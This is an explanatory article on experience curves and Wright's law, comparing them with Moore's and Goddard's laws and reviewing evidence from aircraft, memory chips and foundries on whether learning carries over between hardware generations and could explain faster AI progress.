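# Experience curves across hardware generations and the rate of AI progress

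## What an experience curve is and what it is applied to here

An experience curve relates the cost of a product to the total quantity ever produced. Each time that total doubles, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage. An engineer first published it for aircraft in 1936, and economists have since fitted it to ships, chemicals, machine tools, semiconductors and solar panels. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it may explain why AI systems have lately improved faster. The companies that design AI chips, write software for them and build data centres around them have gone through several generations of hardware, and they may have become better at this work by repeating it.

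### Wright's finding

The engineer was Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. He plotted the cost of an airplane, or one component of it, against the airplane's number in the production sequence. The curves fell steeply at first and then more gently, and they became straight lines on logarithmic axes, as Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*. Wright had little data, covering fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other.

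A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law, so the relation takes the form

C(X) = a · X^(−b)

where X is cumulative output (all units made so far), C(X) is the cost of a unit when output has reached X, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is the experience exponent. Economists also call the relation Wright's law. When output doubles from X to 2X, the cost changes by the factor 2^(−b), whatever X was to begin with. The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b).

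If b = 0.32, then 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80, and the learning rate is 20%. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs about $800, the fourth about $640, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about $109. The first doubling takes one extra unit, and the tenth takes 512. Aircraft makers called this the 80% curve. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gave 80% as the "rate of learning", so readers should check whether a quoted percentage is the share of the cost that remains after each doubling or the reduction.

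The effect can be large, as it was in Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber. The five airplanes that its Seattle plant delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316. Mishina fitted the standard curve to these records and obtained an exponent of 0.472, which means that labour hours fell by 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output.

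C in the formula can mean either the cost of the latest unit or the average cost of all units so far. Cost analysts commonly credit Wright with the average version. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a guidance page of the US Government Accountability Office, has an example in which the first 10 units cost $100 each on average and the first 20 cost $90, so the second 10 must have averaged $80. The choice of version changes the level of the curve but not the learning rate. If the average follows a·X^(−b), the total cost is a·X^(1−b), and the next unit costs (1 − b)·a·X^(−b), which is lower than the average by a constant factor but falls by the same percentage per doubling of X.

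The Boston Consulting Group adopted the phrase "experience curve" in 1966, thirty years after Wright, to distinguish its claim about all of a product's costs from the familiar decline in direct labour on repetitive tasks. According to *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, by the firm's founder, Henderson, the evidence came from semiconductors, where the firm found two price patterns. In one of them, prices fell steadily by about 25% in constant dollars with each doubling of accumulated industry volume. Prices are only a proxy for costs, since sellers can change their margins.

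*Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) writes the law for performance instead of cost, with performance growing as X^b. For AI chips, the usual quantity is performance per dollar, the computing speed that a dollar of chip spending buys. It is the inverse of the cost per unit of speed, so a 20% fall in that cost is a 25% rise in performance per dollar.

### Moore's law, economies of scale and scaling laws

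Moore's law is the best known of several other regularities that produce similar charts. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on a chip spreads its cost over more parts, but beyond some number too many chips come out defective, so at any time there is a number of components at which each one is cheapest. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to rise from about 50 to 65,000 by 1975. He drew his trend line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the doubling time later lengthened to two years.

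Economists have generalised the idea to any technology whose cost falls exponentially with the calendar:

C(t) = C₀ · e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years and m is the yearly rate of decline. The formula does not include cumulative output. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) describes progress under this law as inexorable, meaning that it depends on time and not on anything a firm or government can control.

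Economies of scale depend on current output. A factory that makes 10,000 units a year can divide the work more finely than one that makes 100, and it spreads its fixed costs over more units. Goddard's law, from a 1982 paper, is the version of this idea most similar to Wright's law. It models cost as a power law of annual production, whereas Wright's law uses cumulative production (*Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, 2024).

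The three predict different unit costs when a factory's orders fall. Suppose a factory has made 1,000 units in total, has recently made 500 a year, and now receives orders for only 250. Under Moore's law, its unit cost falls as it would in any other year. Under Goddard's law, the cost rises because annual output has halved. Under an experience curve with b = 0.32, the cost still falls because cumulative output grows from 1,000 to 1,250, but it falls by about 7% instead of the 12% expected in a normal year.

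The three are seldom easy to separate in real factories, because output usually rises year after year and cumulative output rises with it. The B-17 is a partial exception. Boeing cut B-17 production in 1944 as it began to convert the Seattle plant to another bomber, and by December the labour per airplane had climbed back to 21,357 hours, about 39% above the August figure. A pure experience curve cannot produce that rise, because cumulative output had never stopped growing. Wright's own list of causes included an economy of scale, the spreading of set-up time over more units, as well as the growing proficiency of workers. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, counts only one of Wright's three explanations as unambiguously learning, so the curve by itself does not establish that experience causes the savings.

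Machine-learning researchers use some of the same words for different things. Their "learning curve" plots a single model's error against the amount of training it has had. Their "scaling law" relates a trained model's error to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Scaling laws are often power laws too, but their horizontal axis measures the input to one training run, and the next run starts again from zero. The X of an experience curve is the running total of everything the producers have ever made. A laboratory that uses ten times as much computation on its next model moves along a scaling law even if nobody there has learned anything.

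The distinction matters because much of AI progress comes from using more computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates by a research organisation that collects data on the field, attributes the improvement mainly to scale. An experience curve could still explain part of the improvement, to the extent that experience made computation cheaper or produced better results from the same amount of it.

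### Why the experience curve and Moore's law look alike

Wright's law ties cost to output and Moore's law ties it to the date, and one would expect data to show quickly which is right. In 1979 the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out why this is hard. Suppose that annual output grows exponentially at rate g:

q(t) = q₀ · e^(gt)

Cumulative output is the sum of all past output. If the growth has gone on for a long time, that sum is

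X(t) = (q₀/g) · e^(gt)

which grows at the same rate g. Put this into Wright's law, and the cost becomes

C(t) = a · (q₀/g)^(−b) · e^(−bgt)

Everything before the last factor is constant, so the equation reduces to Moore's law with m = b·g. If cost follows an experience curve and output grows exponentially, then cost falls exponentially over time, and a chart of cost over time cannot show which law produced the decline. Conversely, if cost falls exponentially at rate m and cumulative output happens to grow exponentially at rate g, a plot of cost against cumulative output shows a perfect experience curve with exponent b = m/g, even if experience had no effect on cost.

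If b = 0.32 and cumulative output doubles every two years, g is about 0.35 per year and cost falls by about 10.5% a year. If cumulative output doubles every year, cost falls by 20% a year.

The assumption of a long history matters here. When a product starts from nothing, its cumulative output at first grows much faster than g because the early total is so small. In the example with g = 0.35, cumulative output is still growing at twice g two years after the first unit. So an analyst who restarts the count with each new chip will measure faster growth in experience than one who counts every chip since the beginning.

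The historical record supports Sahal. Nagy and colleagues assembled cost and production data for 62 technologies, over spans of 10 to 39 years, and found that cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The exponents they measured directly agreed closely with m/g across the collection. When they used only the data available at an earlier date to forecast later costs, Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Information technologies improved faster than most others in the set but followed the same kind of curve.

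Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out what it would take to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. They related the yearly change in (the logarithm of) cost to the yearly change in cumulative output, with random shocks that build up over time. If output grows at a steady rate, the two laws have the same expected forecast error. Wright's law can forecast better only where the growth of cumulative output fluctuates a lot, because the fluctuations allow a more precise estimate of the exponent. In their data on 51 products and technologies, growth mostly did not fluctuate enough. The laws make different predictions when the pace of growth changes. If cumulative output goes from doubling every two years to doubling every year, Wright's law implies that cost will fall faster, while Moore's law implies that it will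 keep falling at the same rate.

### Hardware generations

A hardware generation is a family of chips that share an architecture, together with the systems built around them. Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin are three successive generations. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rises in spurts, as buyers shift their spending to each new generation.

Applying the experience curve across hardware generations extends it beyond its original use. Wright studied specific airplane designs, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, whereas a Blackwell chip is a different design from a Hopper chip. But even in the classic cases, someone had to decide what counted as the same product. The B-17 went through nine official designations. Mishina treats the last three as one airplane, because Boeing had frozen the basic design by then, and leaves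 out the earlier ones as closer to prototypes. Transistors raise the same problem over a longer period, since a transistor in a modern chip shares little but its function with the separate component of the 1950s.

*Metaprogress functions* (Sahal, 1984) distinguishes learning to use existing production techniques from the learning that underlies the development of new ones. Improving yields on a chip already in production is an example of the first, and designing a better successor based on what engineers know of that chip's shortcomings is an example of the second. An experience curve that runs across hardware generations has to include both kinds of learning.

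For AI hardware there are three places where such learning can happen.

- **Chips.** Designers and manufacturers can learn to get more computing speed from a given area of silicon, to package chips more cheaply and to throw fewer of them away.
- **Software.** Programmers can learn to keep a chip busy. The measure is utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a real workload obtains.
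- **Infrastructure.** Builders and operators can learn to construct data centres faster, to supply them with power and cooling, and to keep many thousands of connected chips running through constant small failures.

The natural measure of experience differs among the three, and might be chips shipped, training runs completed or megawatts of data centre built. These totals need not grow at the same rate, and there is no reason to expect all three curves to have the same exponent.

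### Measuring AI progress

An experience curve gives a cost or a performance per dollar. Here, it might explain progress in what AI systems can do, which has two widely used measures.

Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single scale of general capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that a statistical fit estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The units are arbitrary, with an older model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) set at 130 and a later one (GPT-5) at 150, so only differences between scores and changes in the trend are meaningful.

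The 50% time horizon comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI system is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to the system's success rate as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, which is usually much less.

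Epoch AI noted that when the index was new, a gain of 5 points went roughly with a doubling of the time horizon. Steady progress therefore appears as a straight line on the index and as regular doublings of the time horizon, while acceleration appears as a steeper line and a shorter doubling time. Epoch AI sees a steeper line on its index since late 2024, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, noted that its trend may also have sped up from 2024.

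Neither measure includes a price. Linking an experience curve to either one requires assuming that cheaper or better-used computation lets laboratories train and run more capable models, and that nothing else changed enough to account for the difference. The improvement the curve predicts must also have the same shape as the measured trend. If the exponent b is fixed and output grows at a fixed rate g, the curve predicts exponential improvement at the constant rate b·g, with no acceleration.

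Producers of AI chips, software and infrastructure have accumulated experience over many hardware generations, and some of it still helps them with the newest one. The question is whether the growth of that experience explains why the rate of AI progress has risen.

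## What carries over from one hardware generation to the next

The carry-over, written λ (lambda), is the share of experience from one hardware generation that still lowers cost or raises performance on the next. Suppose a company has made a million chips of one generation and begins to make the next. If none of its experience carries over (λ = 0), the new chip starts its own experience curve. If all of it does (λ = 1), both generations lie on one curve, and the first new chip counts as unit 1,000,001. Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. At λ = 0.3, for example, the million old chips provide as much useful experience as 300,000 new ones.

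### Theories of learning across products

Economists became interested in carry-over because they wanted to know whether experience can keep an economy growing. Wright's formula has no lower limit, so it implies that a producer who repeats the same task will keep finding savings forever. Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, objected that there have been many long periods in which people repeated a task and learned nothing more. For millennia, Europeans used a badly designed harness that partly choked their horses, until the Avars brought a better one in the sixth century. Young also cites a study of fifty years of British steel-rail production, in which learning had no statistically significant effect over the last 25 years. His explanation is that every technology has a physical limit, and that experience moves producers towards it quickly at first, then slowly, and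 eventually not at all.

If so, learning can continue only when it spreads from old products to new ones. Nancy Stokey used this idea in a 1988 growth model in which better goods keep entering production and poorer ones drop out. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, summarise her as saying that learning adds to growth if experience with today's products is especially helpful in making more advanced ones. They studied semiconductors partly because chips come in successive generations, which lets researchers test for this link.

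Young's own model combines learning with invention. He lines up all possible goods in order of technical sophistication, s. At any date, inventors have reached good N, and producers have fully mastered the goods up to T. The labour needed to make one unit of a good is

a · e^(−s) for a mastered good (s ≤ T)

a · e^(−T) · e^(s−T) for an invented good that producers have not yet mastered (T < s ≤ N)

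A good a distance d beyond T therefore takes e^d times as much labour as the most advanced mastered good when it first appears, and e^(−d) times as much once producers have mastered it. At d = 0.5, it takes 65% more labour at first and 39% less in the end. T rises in proportion to the labour employed on goods that producers have not yet mastered, and work on mastered goods does not raise it. Work on any unmastered good lowers the labour needed for all of them, so learning spreads completely.

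The idea that new goods are inferior at first comes from the history of technology. James Watt improved the steam engine in 1765, but for some years after that its main use was to pump water out of mines, and in 1869 waterwheels and turbines still supplied 48.2% of the primary power in American manufacturing. Skills have also carried over from one product to another. Craftsmen who cast church bells in the fourteenth century turned out to be good at casting bronze cannon.

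In this model, market size and the cost of invention determine what limits growth. If markets are small or invention is expensive, nobody invents, and learning eventually stops. If markets are very large or invention is cheap, inventors create new products faster than producers learn to make them, so the speed of learning limits growth. Young shows that subsidizing inventors in this second case has no effect on the long-run growth rate. For hardware, this would mean that a faster release schedule does not raise the long-run rate of improvement unless engineers also learn faster.

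In a 1996 model by Boyan Jovanovic and Yaw Nyarko, a producer becomes more skilled the longer it uses a technology. Switching to a better technology temporarily reduces that skill, and bigger leaps reduce it more. A producer that is very good at the old technology may therefore never switch, while a less skilled rival has less to lose, so it may switch repeatedly and eventually take the lead. Carry-over in this model depends on the size of the leap, so it should be high when a new chip is a modest revision of the old one, and low when the architecture, packaging and cooling all change together.

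### How much difference carry-over can make

A small model helps to judge the size of the effect. It is an illustration with round numbers and does not describe any particular chip. Let x_n be the total output of generation n, and let E_n be the producer's experience at the end of that generation's production run:

E_n = x_n + λ · E_(n−1)

Substituting the same formula for E_(n−1), and then for each earlier generation, gives

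E_n = x_n + λ · x_(n−1) + λ² · x_(n−2) + …

If every generation has m times the output of the one before, each term is λ/m times the term before it. As long as λ is smaller than m, the sum approaches

E_n = x_n / (1 − λ/m)

If output quadruples each generation (m = 4) and experience carries over fully (λ = 1), total experience is 4/3 of x_n. Carry-over adds only a third to the experience from the newest generation because all earlier generations together produced only a third as much. With an experience exponent b of 0.32, which corresponds to a 20% learning rate, the extra third lowers the final unit cost by about 9%.

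The effect is larger when output grows more slowly. The table gives the cost at the end of a generation's run relative to the cost if the producer had started from nothing.

| Growth in output per generation (m) | Half carried over (λ = 0.5) | All carried over (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% lower | 9% lower |
| 2 | 9% lower | 20% lower |
| 1.2 | 16% lower | 44% lower |
| 1 (no growth) | 20% lower | gap widens with every generation |

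Carry-over also lowers costs more at the beginning of a generation than at the end. With m = 4 and λ = 1, a producer starts the new chip with experience equal to a third of the chip's eventual output. After a tenth of the run, its cost is 37% lower than if it had started with no experience. Halfway through, the difference is 15%. Early customers therefore gain most, and a company that introduces a new chip every year or two has more of its output in this early stage than one that sells the same chip for ten years.

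The long-run rate of improvement does not depend on λ, provided the constants a and b stay the same from one generation to the next. Once the ratio of E_n to x_n has settled, experience grows m-fold with each generation, and the final unit cost falls by 1 − m^(−b), or 36% when m = 4, whether a producer carries over everything or nothing. If carry-over rose from nothing to everything, costs would drop by an extra 9% in total, mostly in the first generation after the change, and would then fall at the old rate.

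Carry-over even slows the response of costs to a boom. Suppose output has been doubling with each generation and then quadruples. A producer that starts afresh each time sees its end-of-run experience quadruple, and its cost falls by 36%. With full carry-over, a producer's experience only triples, because the boom does not enlarge the large stock from earlier generations, and its cost falls by 30%. The same stock reduces the effect of a slowdown. If output growth drops from fourfold to twofold per generation, costs fall by 25% with full carry-over and by 20% without it.

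### Evidence from memory chips

Most of the measurements come from dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers. A new DRAM generation typically stores four times as many bits as the one before it, and chips of the same generation from different makers are nearly interchangeable. Manufacturers learn mainly by raising the yield, the share of chips that work. According to Irwin and Klenow, as much as 90% of output can be defective early in a chip's production, and this can fall below 10% later. An OECD report they cite attributed about 80% of the cost of making a DRAM chip in 1982 to yield.

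Irwin and Klenow had quarterly data on prices and shipments for 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips, from those that stored about 4,000 bits (4K) to those that stored about 16 million (16M). They had no cost data for individual firms, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. They assumed that each firm chooses its output in light of what its rivals produce, which makes its profit margin depend on its market share. They also accounted for each firm's incentive to produce more than its current costs justify, since producing more now lowers its later costs.

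The learning rates averaged 20% within a generation. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one more, whether or not the other firm was in the same country.

To test for carry-over, Irwin and Klenow added the previous generation's output to a firm's experience and estimated how much weight that output should have. This is the λ model with only one earlier generation. They treated a 5-volt version of the 16K chip as a separate product, which gave seven pairs of generations.

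| New chip | Earlier chip | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 4K | 0.36 |
| 16K, 5-volt | 16K | about 0 |
| 64K | 16K | 0.31, not statistically significant |
| 256K | 64K | 0 |
| 1M | 256K | 0.13 |
| 4M | 1M | about 0 |
| 16M | 4M | about 0 |

Five of the weights are statistically significant, but three of those are too small to matter. Irwin and Klenow conclude that carry-over is weak and appears in only two of the seven pairs. They point out that seven firms entered the market with the 64K chip without having made the 16K chip, while five firms left. Lack of experience with the old chip therefore cannot have been much of a barrier to entry.

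The 64K result is less clear than that conclusion suggests. Its weight is nearly as large as the 16K weight, and with a standard error of 0.195, the estimate is compatible with anything from no carry-over to about 0.7. A better summary is that two pairs show some carry-over, one is inconclusive and four show practically none.

Where carry-over appears, it also raises the estimated learning rate. For the 16K chip, the rate rises from 29% to 44% when the output of 4K chips counts as experience. For the 1M chip, it rises from 18% to 35%. A firm that begins with a stock of experience goes through fewer doublings while it makes the new chip, so each doubling has to account for more of the observed fall in price. A steep curve with prior experience can produce a similar price history to a shallow curve without it, which makes λ and b hard to estimate separately. The 1M result is also fragile because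 the learning rate for that chip dropped to 1.3% when Irwin and Klenow added a simple time trend to their basic model, which has no carry-over.

Siebert's *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms* (2010) re-examined the 256K chip, using data from the same consulting firm, Dataquest, extended to 1996. Most manufacturers sold two or three generations at once. Each additional 256K chip that such a firm sells takes some sales away from its own 64K and 1M chips, so the firm limits its output. An analyst who ignores this effect would wrongly infer that the firm had little to gain from learning. Siebert estimated a learning rate of 11.7% when he ignored the effect and 20.9% when he accounted for it.

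Siebert also found substantial carry-over. For a firm with average experience, doubling its output of 64K chips lowered the cost of its 256K chip by 12.7%, although this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Experience from two generations back had no significant effect. Siebert describes his result as support for Irwin and Klenow, but their estimate for this pair of chips was zero.

Much of the disagreement may come from how the two studies combine old and new experience. Irwin and Klenow add them together, so the old chips quickly become unimportant as a firm makes more new ones. Siebert gives each kind of experience its own term in his price equation, so doubling a firm's 64K experience saves the same amount of money per chip however many 256K chips the firm has already made. A single total seems more natural unless firms learn something from making 64K chips that they don't learn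 from making 256K chips, in which case separate terms make more sense.

Neither study is compatible with a single curve for all generations. In Siebert's data, the inflation-adjusted price of a 256K chip fell from a peak of $196 to a low of $1.27, a drop of more than 99%. If every generation lay on one curve with b = 0.32 and output quadrupled with each generation, the cost of a chip would fall by only 36% over its production run, because producers would start with so much experience from earlier generations. Shrinking profit margins and general technical progress account for some of the difference, but they seem unlikely to account for all of it.

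In *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, Gruber (1998) found "pervasive" learning between generations of EPROMs, a different kind of memory chip that keeps its contents without power and that users can erase and rewrite. Gruber suggests that this carry-over could explain why Intel led the EPROM market through a series of generations, in contrast to the turnover of firms in DRAM. Persistent leadership is weaker evidence than a cost estimate, though, because patents or loyal customers could keep a firm in front even if it had to relearn how to make every new chip.

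### New processes and contract manufacturing

A new chip often needs a new manufacturing process, which engineers usually develop at one site and use at another. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that some knowledge is lost in the move because it is specific to the conditions where the process was developed. Firms were better at introducing new technologies if they had dedicated development facilities close to the factory and used the same equipment at both sites, so the loss depends partly on how firms organise development. IBM engineers quoted by Irwin and Klenow claimed in 1982 that their plants in Germany and Vermont regularly compared the causes of failed memory chips and that both raised their yields as a result.

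Hatch and Mowery also found an effect that the λ model leaves out. When a factory introduces a new process, it moves scarce engineers to debugging it, which slows learning on the existing processes. A new generation can thus slow the improvement of the old one while both are in production. Hatch and Mowery attribute learning to deliberate efforts to raise yields, not simply to production volume. If they are right, two firms with the same output could carry over quite different amounts of learning, depending on how much engineering time each devotes to it.

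Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning-by-Doing*, found that semiconductor firms were more likely to adopt a new process technology if they had production experience with the immediately preceding one. They found no evidence that experience with older technologies made a difference. The study measures adoption rather than cost, so it gives no value for λ, but its results are consistent with Siebert's finding that experience matters for one generation and then fades.

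A modest λ would produce much the same pattern. If λ is 0.36, experience from two generations back has a weight of only 0.13. If output also quadruples with each generation, that older experience adds less than 1% to the total. An effect this small would be practically impossible to detect.

The most recent estimates concern foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. AI chips are made this way. Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that dominates the foundry business, manufactures them. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) uses a quarterly survey of foundry customers from 2004 to 2019. It is a working paper, revised in February 2026, and has not been peer reviewed. The customers reported what they paid, how many wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on) they bought, and which country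 the foundry was in. The sample excludes memory chips. Because the survey does not identify individual foundries, the model treats each country as a single supplier.

The estimated learning rate depended heavily on what counted as experience. It was 4.5% when a supplier could learn only from its own output of the same technology, 12.4% when its output of other technologies counted too, and 22.3% when foreign output of the same technology also counted. The first figure is low because countries that adopted a technology late, such as China, entered at low prices that then declined slowly. If their experience is counted from zero, it seems to double many times while prices fall little. Including what they had already learned from others reduces the number of doublings, so the same prices imply faster learning.

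In the full model, a wafer of another technology counts as 0.18 of a wafer of the same technology. That weight is within the range Irwin and Klenow found, but its practical effect can be much larger, because a foundry makes many technologies side by side, whereas only one or two earlier chips could contribute in the DRAM studies. If a foundry's cumulative output of all other technologies is ten times its output of the newest, a weight of 0.18 multiplies its experience by 2.8 and, at b = 0.32, lowers its cost by about 28%. Because "other technologies" includes newer ones as well as older ones, the weight measures how widely learning spreads within a supplier, and only part of that is carry-over from one generation to the next.

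### Why the estimates differ

Products differ in how much one generation resembles the next. Irwin and Klenow quote a study of the Japanese chip industry that considers learning specific to each product, because each chip needs its own fabrication process and its own photomasks, the stencils that project a circuit onto the silicon. They also quote an American government report with the opposite view, that work on high-volume memory chips gives other chips better initial yields and faster improvement. Each view could be true of different chips. A foundry that makes a new design with a process it already uses can keep most of its knowledge of that process, and has to relearn mainly what is specific to the design.

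Carry-over also depends on the unit used to count experience. Irwin and Klenow counted chips, and found that a 4K chip was worth 0.36 of a 16K chip as experience. Because a 16K chip holds four times as many bits, old output was worth 1.45 times as much as new output per bit, which is more than full carry-over. The weight of 0.13 for the 1M chip becomes about 0.5 per bit. For AI hardware, the equivalent choice is between counting chips and counting computing power. Since each new AI chip is much faster than the last, counting computing power gives a higher m and makes earlier generations a smaller part of the total.

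None of these studies had a full record of what the chips cost to make, and prices are a particularly poor guide to cost when one generation replaces another. The first firm to sell a new chip has no competitors and can charge a high margin. In Irwin and Klenow's model, with their usual assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price, a monopolist charges 2.25 times its cost, while a firm with a tenth of the market charges 1.06 times. The price would therefore fall by 53% even if the cost never changed. In raw price data, this launch premium looks the same as experience failing to carry over from the previous generation. Irwin and Klenow correct for it, as do Goldberg and colleagues, but the corrections rely on assumptions about competition that cannot be fully tested with the data. A firm may also sell its first chips below cost to learn faster, which would make more of its experience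 appear to carry over than actually does.

Finally, these studies measure learning in manufacturing, but much of the experience that matters for AI hardware is in design. What designers know about the last chip's shortcomings lowers the constant a in the new generation's experience curve, but does not move the producer further along the curve. Irwin and Klenow estimated a separate equation for each generation, with a separate constant for each firm, and they explain that these constants absorb the effects of research done before production began. An advantage that applied equally to every unit of a new chip would therefore be included in the constant, and the estimated carry-over could be zero even if the designers had learned a great deal. The chip studies also do not cover programming, and programmers have to rewrite kernels, the small programs that do the heaviest calculations, for each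 new chip.

Design knowledge could also have a more lasting effect than λ. Full carry-over in manufacturing lowers costs once, by about 9% in the example with fourfold growth, but does not make them fall faster in the long run. If designers lowered a by 30% with every generation, the savings would compound, and costs would fall by 55% per generation instead of 36%. But a can fall because designers have more experience or because their employers spend more on research, and the studies of memory chips and foundries do not separate these causes.

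## Whether experience causes the improvement

A good fit between cost and cumulative output does not show that experience lowered the cost. A growing chipmaker also spends more on research, runs larger factories and buys better equipment, and any of these could lower its costs. Because they all rise along with cumulative output, a chart of cost against any one of them shows much the same steady decline. Lower costs can also increase output, since a cheaper product sells more.

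### Nordhaus's argument

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, raised this problem with economic models of energy and climate change, which had recently adopted experience curves. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate his argument with two equations. In one of them, cost depends on both cumulative output X and time t:

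C = C₀ · X^(−b) · e^(−ht)

Here b is the true experience exponent, and h is the yearly rate at which cost would fall even if experience stopped growing, for example because of discoveries in other industries. The other equation describes annual sales:

q = q₀ · C^(−ε) · e^(dt)

The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and d is the yearly growth of demand at a constant price. The model assumes that price equals cost.

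Suppose that cost falls at a steady rate m, and that annual and cumulative output both grow at a steady rate g. The two equations then become

m = h + b·g

g = d + ε·m

Lower costs raise sales, and higher sales add experience, which lowers costs again. Solving for both rates gives

m = (h + b·d) / (1 − b·ε)

g = (d + ε·h) / (1 − b·ε)

(This requires b·ε to be less than 1, since otherwise the loop would have no steady rate.) An analyst who fits an ordinary experience curve credits the whole decline to experience, and so measures the exponent as

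m/g = (h + b·d) / (d + ε·h) = b + h/g

The estimate is too high by h/g. It is correct only if h is zero, meaning that nothing but experience lowers the cost.

Suppose the true learning rate is 10% (b = 0.152), outside progress lowers cost by 5% a year, demand at a constant price grows by 10% a year, and the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 1. Cost then falls by 7.7% a year and output grows by 17.7%. An analyst who fits an experience curve to these data would measure an exponent of 0.435, or a learning rate of 26%. Even if producers learned nothing (b = 0), the analyst would measure an exponent of one third, or a learning rate of 21%, which is close to the classic figure for aircraft.

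If demand grows only because the price falls (d = 0), the measured exponent is 1/ε, whatever the true value of b. It then reflects only how buyers respond to prices and provides no information about learning.

An inflated exponent can still give accurate forecasts while output grows at a constant rate, because it reproduces the past decline, but it fails when growth changes. If new orders doubled the growth of cumulative output in the example to about 35% a year, the fitted curve would predict that cost falls by 15% a year. In the model, cost would fall by only 10%, because the outside progress does not speed up. Explaining faster AI progress by a faster build-up of experience risks overstating the effect of experience in the same way.

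Adding a time trend to the regression usually fails to separate the effect of experience from that of time, because the logarithm of cumulative output is itself close to a straight line over time. In Nordhaus's data, according to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, adding a trend changed some exponents more than tenfold, and many of the results were far outside the plausible range of 0 to 0.5.

### Forecasting contests

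Another way to compare the laws is by how well they forecast. Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four alternatives on their 62 technologies.

| Law | What determines cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative output | Best forecasts overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative output one year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | The date | Slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | Annual output | Worse for the near future |
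| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual output | Worse far ahead |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative output and the date | Dropped for large, erratic errors |

The five remaining laws differed only slightly. Some technologies were much harder to predict than others, and this variation was about ten times as large as the variation between laws. Wright's law did better than Moore's law in long-range forecasts, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

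The failure of Nordhaus's law is the most relevant result here, because that equation would separate the effect of experience from that of outside progress. It fitted past data well but forecast badly, as formulas with too many parameters for the data typically do. Goddard's law did well enough for Nagy and colleagues to conclude that economies of scale matter too, though they add that annual output seldom fell much in their data, so the law had few chances to fail.

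Lafond and colleagues, in their 2017 study of 51 technologies, worked out how large the errors of an experience curve should be. Suppose an analyst estimates the exponent from n yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead. If cumulative output keeps growing at the same average rate r, the formula is

expected squared error = σ² · [τ + (τ²/n) · r² / (r² + s²)]

where σ is the size of the random yearly shocks to cost and s measures how much the growth of cumulative output fluctuated in the past. The τ in the brackets comes from future shocks, which no method can foresee. The rest comes from errors in the estimated exponent. If output grew perfectly steadily, s is zero, the last fraction is 1, and the formula is the same as for Moore's law. Transistors had r = 0.58 and s = 0.12, which makes the fraction 0.96. Their output was so steady that its fluctuations hardly helped to pin down the exponent.

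Lafond and colleagues compared forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law, basing each forecast on five yearly changes. For Wright's law, they used the actual figures for future output, which a real forecaster would not have. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

Products with very irregular output should provide a better test, but their results are mixed. For titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal, Wright's law had yearly errors about a quarter smaller than Moore's law did. For laser diodes and wind turbines, whose output fluctuated even more, its errors were 12% and 6% larger, respectively. Among the computer hardware in the collection, Wright's law did slightly better for transistors and Moore's law did better for hard disks.

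Some researchers infer from the success of Moore's law that time predicts improvement better than experience does. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk around a steady downward trend and tested it on 53 technologies. Without using any data on output, their formula correctly described how forecast errors grow with time. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, cite an earlier study that Magee co-wrote, which found that performance kept improving exponentially even in fields where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. They conclude that the trend does not depend on effort. However, patents measure effort only indirectly and do not measure production.

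Moore's law also fits poorly over long periods. Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues examined six long records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and rejected a constant exponential rate in all six. Output or research could have changed the pace, but this result does not show which did.

### Wartime production

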